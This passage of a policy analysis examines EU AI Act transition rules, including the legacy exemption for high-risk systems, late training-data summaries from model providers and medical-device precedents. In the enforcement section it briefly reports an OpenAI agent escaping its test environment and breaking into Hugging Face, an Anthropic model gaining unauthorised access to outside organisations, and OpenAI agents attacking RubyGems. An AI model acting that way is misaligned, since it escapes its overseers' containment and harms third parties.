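Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the exemption "a loophole" when speaking to Soares in April 2026, while the amendment was still under negotiation. He objects that it rewards firms most for launching the riskiest systems early, because those systems would otherwise face the most obligations. Laura Caroli, the former negotiator, gave the example of a hiring system, which could stay outside the Act "indefinitely" if it reaches the market before December 2027. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which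 campaigns against corporate lobbying, expects that a large share of the high-risk systems sold before that date will never have to comply.

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, objects to the delay. *The AI Omnibus*, its summary of a joint analysis with eight other organisations, points out that employers, schools, hospitals and police forces already use high-risk systems, so the people affected will have to wait longer for the Act's protection. The organisations also fear that reopening a law before it applies sets a precedent, because companies can then treat the time before a law starts as a second chance to weaken it. The argument is plausible here, since the amendment gave firms more time just before they would have had to comply. But the missing standards would have caused difficulties even without lobbying.

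Spain proposed the most direct remedy, which was to make all older systems comply by 2 August 2030, as systems for public authorities must. In comments that the Council of the European Union collected, it warned that the exemption leaves older systems "devoid of effective regulatory oversight". Spain called the change highly desirable but not a red line, and the final law does not include it.

In the first section's invented example, a firm gained €330,000 by rushing a product out under a permanent exemption. Spain's sunset date of 2 August 2030 would have cut that gain to about €13,000 for sensitive uses, whose rules start two years and eight months earlier. For AI in regulated products, whose rules start exactly two years before the sunset date, the firm would have lost €20,000 by rushing.

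Those figures assume that rushing costs €120,000, which is probably too high for software that needs only one customer to become exempt. If it cost €30,000, rushing a hiring tool would still bring in about €103,000 under Spain's proposal. The sunset date would therefore weaken the incentive to rush but not remove it. It would also limit how long applicants go without the Act's protection.

Defenders of the exemption can appeal to legal certainty, since a firm that sold a lawful product in 2025 shouldn't discover later that it has to withdraw it. Providers of older systems may also lack the records they need to document, as the Act requires, how they chose and checked their training data. A sunset date could then force them to rebuild those systems or abandon them, along with the customers who rely on them. But legislators have accepted this risk for public authorities, which often replace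 their software slowly. They seem to have judged that compliance by 2030 is feasible, and it is hard to see why it would be less feasible for private firms.

The lack of standards is a strong argument for the delay, because providers can't reasonably test a system against criteria that don't exist. It is a much weaker argument for a permanent exemption, because providers can test old systems as well as new ones once the standards are available. It supports the single-unit rule even less, since that rule exempts copies sold years after the standards have come out.

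The third defence is that software changes quickly, so most exemptions will end on their own. This is probably true of products built on the newest models, but a firm can influence whether it keeps its exemption by choosing which updates to make. The law's effect depends on whether competition forces the firm to keep improving its product. A hiring tool that falls behind will lose customers, while a tool for checking tenants or setting insurance prices may stay good enough for years.

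Some buyers will insist on compliance even where the Act doesn't require it, particularly large employers that might have to defend their hiring decisions in court. Smaller employers have less bargaining power and may not know that the exemption exists. Job applicants are the people at risk, but they can't choose the tool and so can't ask for better protection.

### Whether firms are launching early

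Vranken expects some companies to hurry risky systems onto the market before the rules start, and Lagodinsky sees an incentive to do so. Both made these predictions in April 2026, and neither names a firm or product in Soares's article. Caroli's example of a hiring system is hypothetical. By December 2026 the cut-off was still a year away, and a firm that needs only one sale before then has no reason to hurry until late 2027.

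A rush will also be hard to recognise, because AI companies release new products all the time and a launch in November 2027 may have nothing to do with the law. Better evidence would be an unusual number of first sales just before December 2027, particularly of unfinished products or free pilots with a single customer. Researchers could compare hiring tools with similar software that the high-risk list doesn't cover. If launches bunch before then only among hiring tools, the law is the likely cause. Without a register of exempt systems, though, researchers would have to collect the launch dates themselves.

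The exemption can leave a large gap even if no firm rushes to release systems before the deadline. Employers already use ranking software, banks already use software to score borrowers, and firms will release more such tools in the ordinary course of business before December 2027. All of these tools become exempt if their first sale was lawful. The number of exempt systems may depend more on ordinary releases than on strategic ones, and the sixteen-month postponement increases it either way.

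### Other law that covers exempt systems

The exemption concerns only the AI Act. Article 2 leaves data protection, consumer protection and product safety law in place, and it lets member states keep or adopt rules that protect workers better. People affected by an exempt system can still rely on these laws, though none requires the provider to do the kind of assessment the AI Act would.

Data protection law comes closest to filling this gap. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made solely by computer that significantly affect a person, and its preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. Where such decisions are allowed, the applicant can usually demand human review. Having a recruiter simply approve the software's ranking may not be enough to avoid this rule. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice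 held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on the score.

Much of this responsibility falls on the employer, who decides how to use applicants' data, rather than the firm that wrote the software. The AI Act would place the main duties on the provider, who can examine and correct the model. A small retailer that bought an exempt tool may have to explain a ranking it doesn't understand and cannot change.

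Equality law has a similar limit. EU directives forbid employers to discriminate on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, age or disability, whether a person or a program makes the selection. If an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the burden of proof shifts to the employer, but those facts are difficult to find. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice decided that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, although a court may take into account the employer's refusal to disclose any information. The technical documentation that the AI Act requires could help applicants find such facts, but an exempt provider doesn't have to produce it.

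Some sectors have stricter rules. A medical device that contains AI still needs any certificate that device law requires. The 2023 consumer credit directive gives borrowers a right to human intervention when a lender assesses them automatically. The 2024 directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, limits automated monitoring and decisions for people such as delivery riders. None of these rules protects an office worker who applies for a job through an exempt hiring tool.

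Liability law also exempts older products from its new rules. The new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, which the 1985 directive left unclear. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that day. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. This cut-off falls almost a year before the AI Act's, so a hiring tool that a firm sells in November 2027 would be exempt from the AI Act's high-risk rules but covered by the new directive.

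The directive will do little for rejected applicants, however. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability to make other claims for damages easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

The directive is more useful to someone injured by an exempt AI system, for example through a fault in a product's safety function, but the exemption still makes the claim harder. A court must presume that a product is defective if the injured person demonstrates that it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. The AI Act's requirements do not apply to an exempt system, so the injured person has to find a breach of some other safety law or prove the defect in another way.

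## General-purpose AI models: duties in 2025, fines in 2026, older models in 2027

A hiring tool that reaches the market before the AI Act's deadline may never have to comply with the Act. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, have no such permanent exemption. Even the oldest must comply by 2 August 2027 if their providers still offer them. But for a year, providers of new models had duties that nobody could enforce.

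### The three dates

Anyone who has placed a new general-purpose model on the EU market since 2 August 2025 has had to comply from the first day. The Commission's enforcement powers started a year later, on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider can also be fined for giving misleading answers or refusing access to its model. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

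Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on its model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. The summary duty also covers open-source models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The summary is meant to help copyright holders and others find out whether a developer has used their material.

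Providers of the largest models have further duties. If a provider uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", meaning a society-wide risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching or expecting to reach that threshold, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

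Providers had little time to prepare for the details. The Commission received a voluntary Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, published guidelines on 18 July and issued the template for the training summary on 24 July, nine days before the duty began. The AI Office promised to spend the first year helping providers comply, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. The rules for general-purpose models are therefore a trial of the sequence Austria proposed for high-risk systems, in which duties apply before penalties.

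Older models face lighter requirements even in 2027. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that their providers need not retrain them or remove data from them where that is impossible. If information about the training data is unavailable, or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve, the provider can leave it out of the summary and explain why.

### New model or new version

Developers release models every few weeks, often as improved versions of ones already on sale. Such a release had to comply in August 2025 if it counts as a new model, and otherwise has until August 2027.

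Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins when its developer starts pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which the model learns from a huge body of text and other data. Whatever the same developer does to the model afterwards counts as part of the same model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, confirms that this includes fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.

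A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, and it then has to document only the modification. The original developer has no such threshold, so it could use far more than a third on further training and still have the same model.

If a developer finished a pre-training run in early 2025 and sold a first version in July, a much better version from the same run, released in March 2026, would be the same model on the Commission's reading. Its provider would seem to have until August 2027 to publish a summary. A single early release could give a whole series of products two more years. This resembles the single-unit rule for high-risk systems, except that it has an end date and allows far bigger changes.

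The guidelines are not binding, as the law firm Freshfields points out in *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them. In practice, outsiders also rarely know which pre-training run a product came from. Developers choose version numbers for marketing, so a jump from 4 to 5 need not mean a new run.

### Did developers launch early?

The rules gave developers a reason to put a new model on the market by 1 August 2025. The table lists the main releases by six developers in the two months before and the two months after that date. It uses the dates of the companies' announcements and omits small and specialised models.

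| Developer | 1 June to 1 August 2025 | 2 August to 30 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3-pro (10 June) | gpt-oss (5 August), GPT-5 (7 August) |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, full release (17 June); Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (1 August) | None |
| Anthropic | None | Claude Opus 4.1 (5 August), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29 September) |
| xAI | Grok 4 (9 July) | Grok 4 Fast (19 September) |
| Mistral | Magistral (10 June) | Mistral Medium 3.1 (12 August) |
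| Meta | None | None |

Five models were released before the deadline and six after it, so releases did not cluster ahead of it. The only one in the final week, Deep Think, was a slower reasoning mode for Gemini 2.5, which was already on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic together released three models in the first week after the duties began, when releasing them a few days earlier would have put them before the deadline.

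Eleven releases are too few to establish whether firms timed launches around the deadline, though. At about one release every eleven days, any given week has nearly an even chance of containing a launch, regardless of the law. Competitors also react to each other, which produces clusters of launches unrelated to the law. A firm might have moved a launch from September to July, but only its internal schedule would show the change. The dates also don't rule out that the deadline was a minor factor for some firm.

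The paperwork is unlikely to decide when a developer launches a model. The training-data summary is a short form, and large developers already ran safety tests before the Act required them. By comparison, training a leading model costs tens or hundreds of millions of euros, and launching a week before a competitor can be worth a great deal. Disclosure could matter more than the paperwork, since a list of sources may help copyright holders sue. But a developer that wanted to avoid disclosure in 2025 didn't need to rush a model out before the duties began. It could more easily launch when it liked and not publish the summary, since it could not be fined until 2026.

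August 2026 is a weaker test because no model gained an exemption by launching before it. The date changed only the Commission's powers to enforce duties that already applied. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and OpenAI had released its GPT-5.6 models by 7 August. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, which suggests a launch around then. These cases are too few to show a pattern in either direction.

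Data protection law seems to have the opposite effect, slowing the arrival of language models in Europe, according to a study covered in Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026). A developer worried about the AI Act could likewise launch late in Europe or not at all, and a list of worldwide release dates would not show this.

### GPT-5

On 1 August 2025, the newsletter VasuGPT (2025) claimed in *Why Is OpenAI Rushing GPT-5?* that OpenAI was racing to release the model before the Act's disclosure duties began. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, five days after the duties began. The company may have tried to meet the date and missed it, but the newsletter is a weak source and the launch date is evidence against its claim.

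Later that month, according to the anonymous article *OpenAI's EU AI Act Statement Skips Training Data* (2026), Euractiv's Maximilian Henning reported that GPT-5 appeared to lack both the training summary and the copyright policy. OpenAI had by then signed the Code of Practice, which commits signatories to a copyright policy. It published only one sentence about GPT-5's training data, in the system card, the document that accompanies a release. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) quotes that sentence, which mentions public internet data, data from partners, and data from users and human trainers. The Commission's template asks for much more, including the size of the data, the names of the large public datasets, and the most important websites the developer copied.

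OpenAI now states on its help page *EU AI Act* that it publishes summaries in accordance with its obligations. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026 and lists 11 December 2025 as the day the model reached the EU market. The summary was due that day, so by the date it carries it was 231 days late, and fines became possible three days afterwards. OpenAI dated the GPT-5.5 summary 29 July. The anonymous article, written at the end of July, found no summaries from OpenAI, so the company may have put them online after the dates they carry.

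None of these summaries is for GPT-5. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin keeps an online list of published and missing summaries, *GPAI Training Transparency*, and GPT-5 is in neither group. If OpenAI developed GPT-5 from a pre-training run that had already produced a model on the market, as some outside analysts suspected, the summary isn't due until August 2027. If GPT-5 came from a new run, the summary has been overdue since launch.

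OpenAI describes GPT-5.2 as "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model", which separates it from GPT-5 but doesn't show where GPT-5 came from. To settle that, OpenAI would have to disclose which pre-training run it used for GPT-5, and the Commission can now ask for this information. But OpenAI removed the original GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, six months before anyone could have fined the company, though developers could still use the model in their own software.

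### How many developers published a summary

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that an exhaustive search up to 12 January 2026 found five public summaries of training content. None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI, although the template had been available for more than five months and several of these firms had released new models. The researchers scored the five summaries against 242 questions on transparency and usefulness.

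Small developers did best. The Swiss AI Initiative, a public research project, got top marks for its model Apertus, and Hugging Face, which hosts open models, also did well. Only Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), the same researchers argue that well-funded laboratories should certainly be able to do what small teams did, and that these laboratories were presumably exploiting the year without enforcement.

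| Date of count | Summaries found | Models the lab considers to lack one |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | 5 | Not counted |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| Later in 2026 | 80 | 46 |

The second count, in AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), came five days after the Commission's powers started. Many of the additional summaries had appeared as that date approached. Although the large developers released models when it suited them, this is the clearest sign that they timed the publication of overdue summaries to avoid the risk of enforcement.

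The counts are approximate because researchers may have missed summaries that were hard to find, and one document may cover several models. The list of missing summaries is a preliminary judgement that depends on which models count as new. For example, it includes Claude Opus 4.1, which would have until 2027 if Anthropic built it on the same training run as Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025.

Anthropic's entries still show the effect of the year without fines. The lab found no summary for any of the six models from Opus 4.1 to the 4.6 generation, but found summaries for Opus 4.7 and most of Anthropic's later models. Google has the most entries without a summary, 14 of the 46. Microsoft has published summaries even for Phi-1 and Phi-2, two small models from 2023 whose summaries aren't due until August 2027. Developers can evidently comply early for old models, at least for small ones whose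 records they kept.

Intent is harder to establish than lateness. Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller of Open Future, a think tank, suggest that the companies were "buying time" and waiting for a competitor to publish first. They also suggest that the companies may not have wanted full summaries to reveal how similar everyone's training data is. The late template is a partial defence for a model launched in the first weeks of August 2025, but not for one launched in December.

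The published summaries contain little detail. In August the lab's average grade was a C for transparency and between C-minus and D for usefulness. The template asks for the main domains from which a developer collected data, but no provider had named specific websites. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 lists categories instead, such as "legal and government resources", and names only one public dataset, Common Crawl, without specifying the version. A copyright holder can't tell from it whether OpenAI used a particular newspaper or forum. A deadline with fines got providers to fill in the template, and it is now up to the AI Office to judge whether their answers are adequate.

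### Enforcement since August 2026

In August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests, asking more than 30 companies about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. They included developers that had published no training summary or had ignored informal questions. The office separately asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, access for outside evaluators and the monitoring of models in use. A company that doesn't answer gets a second request, and can be fined if it ignores that one too.

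The requests may already have had some effect. By 7 August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. Its later list also includes ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek. Better searching might explain some of these additions, but such firms had little reason to publish while nobody could act against them.

During the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Commission asked both companies for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, presumably in part because a developer may be testing a model it has not yet placed on the market.

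On 11 September a European Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. No fine against a model provider appears to have become public by early December 2026.

The year without enforcement also affected incident reports. Developers of the largest new models have had to report serious incidents "without undue delay" since August 2025, but a provider that failed to do so in May 2026 faced no fine at the time. That month, OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Cornelißen recounts that the attack became widely known only when researchers published their findings in September.

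As with the bans, a provider that ended its breach before August 2026 probably can't be fined for it, but one that still has no training summary can be fined. The delayed fines thus gave providers a year in which they could put off disclosure without being fined, and those that waited the full year seem to have lost only some goodwill.

### Marking AI-generated content: four extra months

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires the output of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to have a machine-readable mark, so that software can recognise it as artificial. The provider of the finished system, such as a chatbot or image generator, must add the mark. This duty started on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December 2026 for those already on the market.

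This legacy exemption gives extra time only for the technical marking, according to an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis cited in Gao (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Since August, both new and existing chatbots have had to make clear that they are AI, and organisations that publish deepfakes have had to label them. The Commission had proposed giving existing systems six months, until February 2027, but legislators cut this to four.

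Four months is too short to justify much of a rush to launch. In the hypothetical example from the first section, compliance costs €200,000 once and €50,000 a year. A firm that launches just before the date avoids about €17,000 in running costs and gains roughly €4,000 in interest by paying the €200,000 later. Even a cheap rush costing €30,000 would lose money, though it would have roughly broken even under the Commission's six months.

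The exemption for older models lasts two years, which is a long time for an AI model. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service in July 2025, less than five months after launch. A provider that launched a model in July 2025 and retires it in early 2027 will never have to publish a summary for it. When developers replace models this quickly, the exemption's end date does little to remove the reason to rush a launch.

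A short exemption also works only if providers can fulfil the duty in time. Methods for marking images are fairly mature. OpenAI attaches signed metadata to images, which a screenshot can remove, and also uses invisible watermarks that survive screenshots. Text is harder to mark because rewriting a few sentences can destroy the statistical pattern used as a mark. Gao reports that more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, had signed a voluntary code on marking and labelling by mid-August.

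OpenAI offers business customers text watermarking as an optional setting, according to its help page. The Act requires the provider of the finished system to mark AI output, so a firm that sells a writing tool built on OpenAI's model may have to find that setting itself. The firm's four months to comply ended on 2 December.

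## The EU Medical Device Regulation: old certificates extended to 2027 and 2028

None of the AI Act's high-risk deadlines has arrived yet, so nobody can observe how firms behave around them. The closest precedent in EU law is the regulation of medical devices. Legislators replaced those rules in 2017 and temporarily let manufacturers keep selling devices approved under the old rules. Legislators have since moved the transition deadlines three times.

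### What Article 120 allowed

The Medical Device Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, replaced two directives from the early 1990s. Two scandals prompted the change, as Mohn and Zehnder (2023) recount in *Medical device regulation (MDR) from a dental perspective*. A manufacturer had filled breast implants with technical-grade silicone, and metal hip implants had harmed patients.

Both the old and the new rules sort devices into risk classes, from I (lowest) through IIa and IIb to III. Makers of most class I devices, such as examination gloves, declare compliance without an outside check. For higher classes, a notified body must assess the maker and issue a certificate lasting up to five years. The regulation kept this structure but raised the standard of clinical evidence, tightened the supervision of notified bodies and moved many devices up a class.

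The Regulation entered into force in May 2017, and new devices were to comply from 26 May 2020. Old devices also needed a fresh assessment, which Mohn and Zehnder call the "no grandfathering" rule, but Article 120 gave their makers extra time. A maker with a valid old certificate could keep placing the device on the market until 26 May 2024 at the latest. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EU Medical Devices Regulation*, the device had to keep meeting the old directive, without "significant changes" in its design and intended purpose. The AI Act's legacy exemption has similar wording on design changes.

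The exemption covered only the assessment before sale. From the date the regulation applied, makers of old devices had to follow its much stricter rules on monitoring products in use and reporting serious incidents. Niemiec (2022), in *Will the EU Medical Device Regulation help to improve the safety*, notes that the old directive mentioned monitoring without defining it, while the regulation makes manufacturers collect and analyse data on a device throughout its life and act on what they find. If a device seriously injures a patient in 2026, the manufacturer must therefore report it under the same rules whether the device is old or new. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the provider of an exempt hiring tool does not have to report anything.

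Makers also had to register their devices immediately, but this was delayed in practice because EUDAMED, the EU database meant to hold the records, was still not fully working in early 2025.

Notified bodies had checked and certified the old devices under the directives, but it is hard to establish how thorough those checks were because the certificates were not public. For *Survey of Notified Bodies reveals very limited use of conditional certification* (2025), Dobrzynska, Rejon-Parrilla and colleagues asked 40 notified bodies about their high-risk devices and got 13 replies. Eleven of these bodies had issued about 2,600 certificates between August 2012 and May 2021 and turned down 327 applications, or roughly one in nine. Only about 1 per cent of the certificates carried restrictions. One body described three cases where it certified a promising device on condition that the maker collected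 more data, and in one of them the data led it to cancel the certificate. Three cases are a tiny sample, but they support the legislators' choice to start the monitoring duties first.

### How the dates moved

The original text gave no extra time to makers of class I devices that the regulation moved to a higher class, because they had no old certificates. Software was especially exposed to this problem. Bristows' *Good news for manufacturers of up-classified Class I medical devices* explains that makers of up-classified devices would have had to stop selling them in May 2020 unless a notified body had certified them, at a time when few notified bodies were available.

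Legislators changed this with a corrigendum, which is normally used to fix drafting errors. Sidley's *Global Life Sciences* (2020) gives the publication date as 27 December 2019, five months before the deadline. *European Parliament adopts second round of MDR*, a news report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, says the correction was unusual because it changed the substance of the law.

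The next two changes were ordinary amendments, one made in April 2020 in response to the COVID-19 pandemic and the other in March 2023 in response to fears of shortages.

| Version of the law | New devices must comply from | Devices with old certificates can enter the market until | Self-declared devices that now need a notified body can enter the market until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2017 | 26 May 2020 | 26 May 2024 | 26 May 2020 |
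| Corrigendum, December 2019 | 26 May 2020 | 26 May 2024 | 26 May 2024 |
| Amendment, April 2020 | 26 May 2021 | 26 May 2024 | 26 May 2024 |
| Amendment, March 2023 | 26 May 2021 | 31 December 2027 or 2028, by risk class | 31 December 2028 |

The 2020 amendment did not change the end date, so it shortened the transition for old devices from four years to three. But it also gave makers another year to launch devices under the old rules.

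### Renewing early

Notified bodies could issue and renew certificates under the old rules until the Regulation's date of application. A manufacturer whose certificate was due to expire in 2022 could renew it in early 2021 and keep selling until May 2024 without the new assessment. This is a form of pre-buying in which companies get certificates early rather than goods.

The expiry dates suggest that many makers did this. BSI's *Will the EU Medical Devices Regulations certificate cliff edge in 2024* reports a survey by the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of member state representatives that the Commission chairs. In 2022 there were 22,793 valid old certificates, 75 per cent of which were due to expire in 2024. BSI, itself a notified body, infers that makers had tried to keep their old certificates valid for as long as possible.

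Some of that peak is automatic, though, because the law made old certificates that would otherwise have run into 2025 or 2026 expire on the same day in May 2024. The European Commission listed 24,915 old certificates with expiry dates between 26 May 2021 and 26 May 2024. As a rough benchmark for this effect, if notified bodies had issued them evenly over the five years before 26 May 2021, about 12,000 would have expired in 2024, including those cut short, but 17,095 did. About 8,000 would have expired by the end of 2022, but only 3,509 did.

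On that estimate, early renewals account for perhaps 5,000 certificates, a fifth of the total. The figure is crude because notified bodies never issue certificates evenly, and a burst of new devices before the deadline would produce the same pattern. Renewing early was lawful, and often the only option for a manufacturer that couldn't find a notified body to assess it under the new rules.

Other counts of the old certificates range from about 18,000, which covers only members of Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, to 25,034 in a set of European Commission slides. The counts have different dates and include replies from different bodies, but all are far higher than the number of new certificates.

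### Why so few makers had new certificates

By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications under the new regulation and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. At that pace, the bodies expected to have issued about 7,000 by May 2024.

The order of the dates was partly to blame. The rules on notified bodies applied from November 2017, two and a half years before manufacturers' duties. That is the usual order, but the gap was too short. Every existing notified body had to be designated again, which took 842 days on average according to the Commission. A body that applied on the first possible day and took the average time would have been designated in March 2020, ten weeks before the original deadline for new devices.

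Taylor Wessing's *Has the MDCG found the answer to the slow rate of* (2022) notes that BSI, the quickest body, could issue new certificates from January 2019, while the third body could not do so until August of that year. Makers therefore had at most 64 months to get their old devices through the new assessment. After 39 of those months, more than 85 per cent of the devices with old certificates still had no new one.

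By January 2023 there were 36 designated bodies, about half as many as had worked under the old directives ten years earlier. That number overstates capacity, because most of them issue few certificates. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) reports that half of the group's 41 members had issued 68 or fewer certificates under the new rules for devices and diagnostic tests by the end of 2025, while two had issued more than 1,000 each.

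A shortage of assessors can explain why 8,120 applications had produced only 1,990 certificates. It explains less well the gap between 22,793 old certificates and 8,120 applications. It seems nobody had yet applied to replace well over half of the old certificates, though the comparison is inexact because one application can cover several old certificates and some applications concerned new devices. A certificate covering both the maker's quality system and the product usually took 13 to 18 months, so a maker that wanted to be certain of having one by May 2024 had to apply by about November 2022.

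Some makers had tried to find a notified body and failed. MedTech Europe (2022), the industry's trade association, reported that between 15 and 30 per cent of small and medium-sized firms had no access to one under the new rules. The association was campaigning for relief at the time, so its figures call for some caution. The notified bodies, in turn, had an interest in blaming makers for the delay. They complained of incomplete applications and still do. In early 2026, only 14 of 52 bodies said that more than half of the submissions they received were complete.

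### The 2023 extension and its conditions

In June 2022 the MDCG warned makers that devices without a new certificate would lose access to the EU market after May 2024, except in rare circumstances, as Eglovitch (2022) reported in *MDCG urges manufacturers to use MDR transition period wisely*. In August, in *Transition to the MDR and IVDR* (2022), the group set out 19 measures to speed up certification and again told makers not to wait until the end of the transition. The Commission proposed an extension in January 2023. Parliament backed it by 537 votes to 3, according to Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation, and the extension became law in March, nine months after the June warning.

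In the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), better known as Regulation 2023/607, legislators gave class III devices and most class IIb implants until 31 December 2027, and other devices until 31 December 2028. The riskier the device, the less time its maker got. To use the extra time, a maker had to meet several conditions:

- The device still complies with the old directive, and its design and intended purpose have not changed significantly.
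- It presents no unacceptable risk to health or safety.
- By 26 May 2024, the maker had a quality management system that meets the new rules and had formally applied to a notified body, either for the device or for one that will replace it.
- By 26 September 2024, the two had signed an agreement.

Most of these conditions rely on the maker's own statement that it meets them. The Commission explained that nobody would systematically check safety or verify the quality system at that stage. However, the application and the agreement leave a dated record at a notified body, and a maker that had done nothing by May 2024 lost the extension.

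The extension also revived certificates that had already expired, provided that the maker had signed an agreement with a notified body before the expiry date or a national authority had intervened. Authorities had begun to intervene before the extension. The MDCG (2022) had agreed a common approach under which they could give a maker a deadline to comply instead of taking a safe device off the market.

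Legislators also removed the May 2025 deadline for distributors to sell old devices already in the supply chain, so that nobody has to throw away safe products. The Commission did no impact assessment, citing urgency.

### What makers did next

MDCG's *Notice to manufacturers and notified bodies to ensure timely compliance* (2023) reported "limited progress" three months after the extension. By June 2023, manufacturers had filed around 13,000 applications, compared with more than 24,000 old certificates, and notified bodies had issued 3,900 new certificates.

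The rush of applications came with the deadline. The increases below come from running totals in the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which surveys all notified bodies for the Commission about every two months.

| Period | Applications filed |
|---|---|
| November and December 2023 | 1,427 |
| January and February 2024 | 1,336 |
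| March and April 2024 | 2,849 |
| May and June 2024 (deadline 26 May) | 2,944 |
| July and August 2024 | 818 |
| September and October 2024 | 1,197 |

Applications doubled in the four months around the deadline and then fell to less than a third of the peak. The totals also include new devices and changes to certificates, which are unrelated to the deadline, so the increase among old devices alone was probably steeper. Makers evidently could apply when they had to, and many presumably had most of the paperwork ready, since a formal application takes months to prepare.

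By 28 February 2026, makers had filed 31,902 applications and notified bodies had issued about 18,000 certificates. The difference is not all backlog, because 9,724 of the applications were for changes to certificates that makers already held. Only about 9,700 of the certificates issued were first-time certificates, and the others were mostly updates and the like. Since one new certificate can replace several old ones, these figures don't show how many old devices have completed the move.

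Notified bodies had refused 989 applications, most often because the device was outside the body's field or the application was incomplete. Few refusals were for lack of resources, but a body at full capacity may well turn manufacturers away before they formally apply.

Makers that signed with a notified body by September 2024 have at least 39 months before the first new deadline. About half of notified bodies need 13 to 18 months for a combined certificate, and nearly a third need 19 to 24. At that pace, most makers should finish in time. If many miss the deadline again, a shortage of assessors will be a much less convincing excuse than in 2022.

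### Software and Rule 11

The device rules come closest to the AI Act on software, because much of it went on sale without outside assessment. Under the old directive, makers could put many programs in class I and declare compliance themselves. The regulation has a separate rule for software, Rule 11, which puts a program that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa. The program is class IIb if a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Only software outside these and similar categories stays in class I. Niemiec expects most medical AI to fall into class IIa or IIb, and so to need a notified body.

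Self-declared software could still use the transition if its maker had drawn up the declaration of conformity before 26 May 2021. This condition does not depend on when the software was first sold. The maker could originally sell the software until May 2024, and the 2023 amendment extended this to the end of 2028 for makers that applied to a notified body on time.

The 2023 amendment gives riskier devices less time only if they have an old certificate. Self-declared devices have until 31 December 2028 whatever their new class. Suppose a maker declared in 2021 that its program for guiding stroke treatment was a class I device. Under Rule 11 the program would probably be in class III, because a wrong decision can kill. It can still enter the market for a year longer than a pacemaker that a notified body has examined, which must have its new certificate by the end of 2027. The legislators do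 not explain this difference in the preamble. They may have wanted to spread out the notified bodies' work, since self-declared devices had never been assessed and their makers had the most to learn.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the AI products that took this route. Surveys of notified bodies miss these products because they count old certificates, which self-declared products never had. Makers had to notify a national authority of their class I devices, but the national registers are scattered and rarely identify AI. EUDAMED should eventually allow a count, at least of products still on sale.

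More is known about the evidence behind medical AI in general. Niemiec lists recurring weaknesses in the published studies. Developers often tested a system on its own training data, or on old records instead of current patients, and randomised trials were rare. Any of these weaknesses can make a system look more accurate than it will be in a hospital. In 2021 the radiology researcher Kicky van Leeuwen and colleagues looked for peer-reviewed evidence on 100 AI products for radiology that were on sale in Europe, and found none for 64 of them. The sample included both self-declared products and products that notified bodies had certified, so the lack of evidence was not confined to products without an outside check.

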